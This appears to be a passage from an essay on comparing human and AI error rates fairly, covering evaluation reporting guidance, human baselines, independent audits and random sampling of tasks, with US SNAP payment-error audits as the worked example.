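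The RAVE checklist for crash studies is narrower and more practical. As Lin and colleagues summarise it, the crashes and the miles on both sides must match, and the analysis must account for location, road type and driving conditions. An evaluator in another field can apply the same principle but has to work out which conditions matter there.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Under STREAM, a developer that uses a human baseline, meaning a measurement of how well people do on an AI test, should describe who the people were, how it recruited them, how it got them to perform, and how their test differed from the AI's. It should also report how far human graders agreed or, if it used an automated grader, whether it compared that grader with human or other automated graders.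 STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed comparison could still meet all of its requirements.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe how to run the human test. People should get the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, because the aim is to compare AI with human abilities in general. An employer instead needs a sample of people who do the job. Identical conditions may also be wrong for an employer, for example if they require clinicians to write notes from a recording. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work.

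All such guidance faces what Lin and colleagues call a tension between access and independence. The company that operates an AI usually has both the best data on it and the strongest interest in the result. Excluding the company would often make a good comparison impossible, so they recommend published methods, outside audits and controlled access to the data. They also recommend deciding what to collect before deployment, because if nobody counts the tasks from the start, the total may be impossible to reconstruct later.

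### Must people be recorded as closely as machines?

Employers can keep equal records without watching their staff as completely as software logs an AI. Such surveillance would mean recording consultations, screens and conversations all day, including those of patients and customers who never agreed to it. Data protection law restricts this in many countries. Surveillance could also make the records worse, because people who fear punishment report fewer of their own mistakes.

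A fair comparison can use a random sample of the staff's tasks instead of a full record of their work. Checking 384 randomly chosen tasks is enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 3 percentage points, whether the staff complete 10,000 tasks a year or a million. The organisation can then check a random sample of the AI's tasks in the same way and leave the rest of the AI's log out of the comparison. It can still use the full log to find faults.

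SNAP has worked like this for years. Each month, as Chohlas-Wood explains, every state draws a random sample of households receiving benefits. Auditors review the case files, interview the household again and collect new information to work out the correct payment. In the 2024 financial year, they counted a payment as wrong only if it was off by more than $56. The official error rate is the total amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits, so large errors count for more than small ones.

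The programme therefore measures errors by searching for them, without relying on caseworkers to report their own or recording everything they do. If a state let an AI decide some of its cases, the same auditors could review a sample of those too, without knowing whether a caseworker or the AI had made each decision, and the results would be directly comparable.

The auditors need protection from pressure. From October 2027, states with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which could come to billions of dollars for some states. Each state's own auditors review its cases, so the state would save money if they looked less carefully. People from outside the state should recheck some of the cases, and planted errors would show whether the auditors were catching a smaller share of errors over time.

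Sampling is still somewhat intrusive, because it means reviewing people's work. An employer can limit the intrusion by telling staff how the sample works, deleting material after the review and reporting results for the group. If the sample is a few hundred tasks spread over many people, the employer learns little about any one person, so the sample is a poor basis for discipline and staff have less reason to fear it.

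Random sampling works badly for rare, serious errors. If an error happens once in 10,000 tasks, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Recording all the work would not solve this unless someone also reviewed the recordings. For errors that rare, it is better to count harms that come to light whether a person or an AI caused them, such as deaths, insurance claims or cancers diagnosed between routine screenings.
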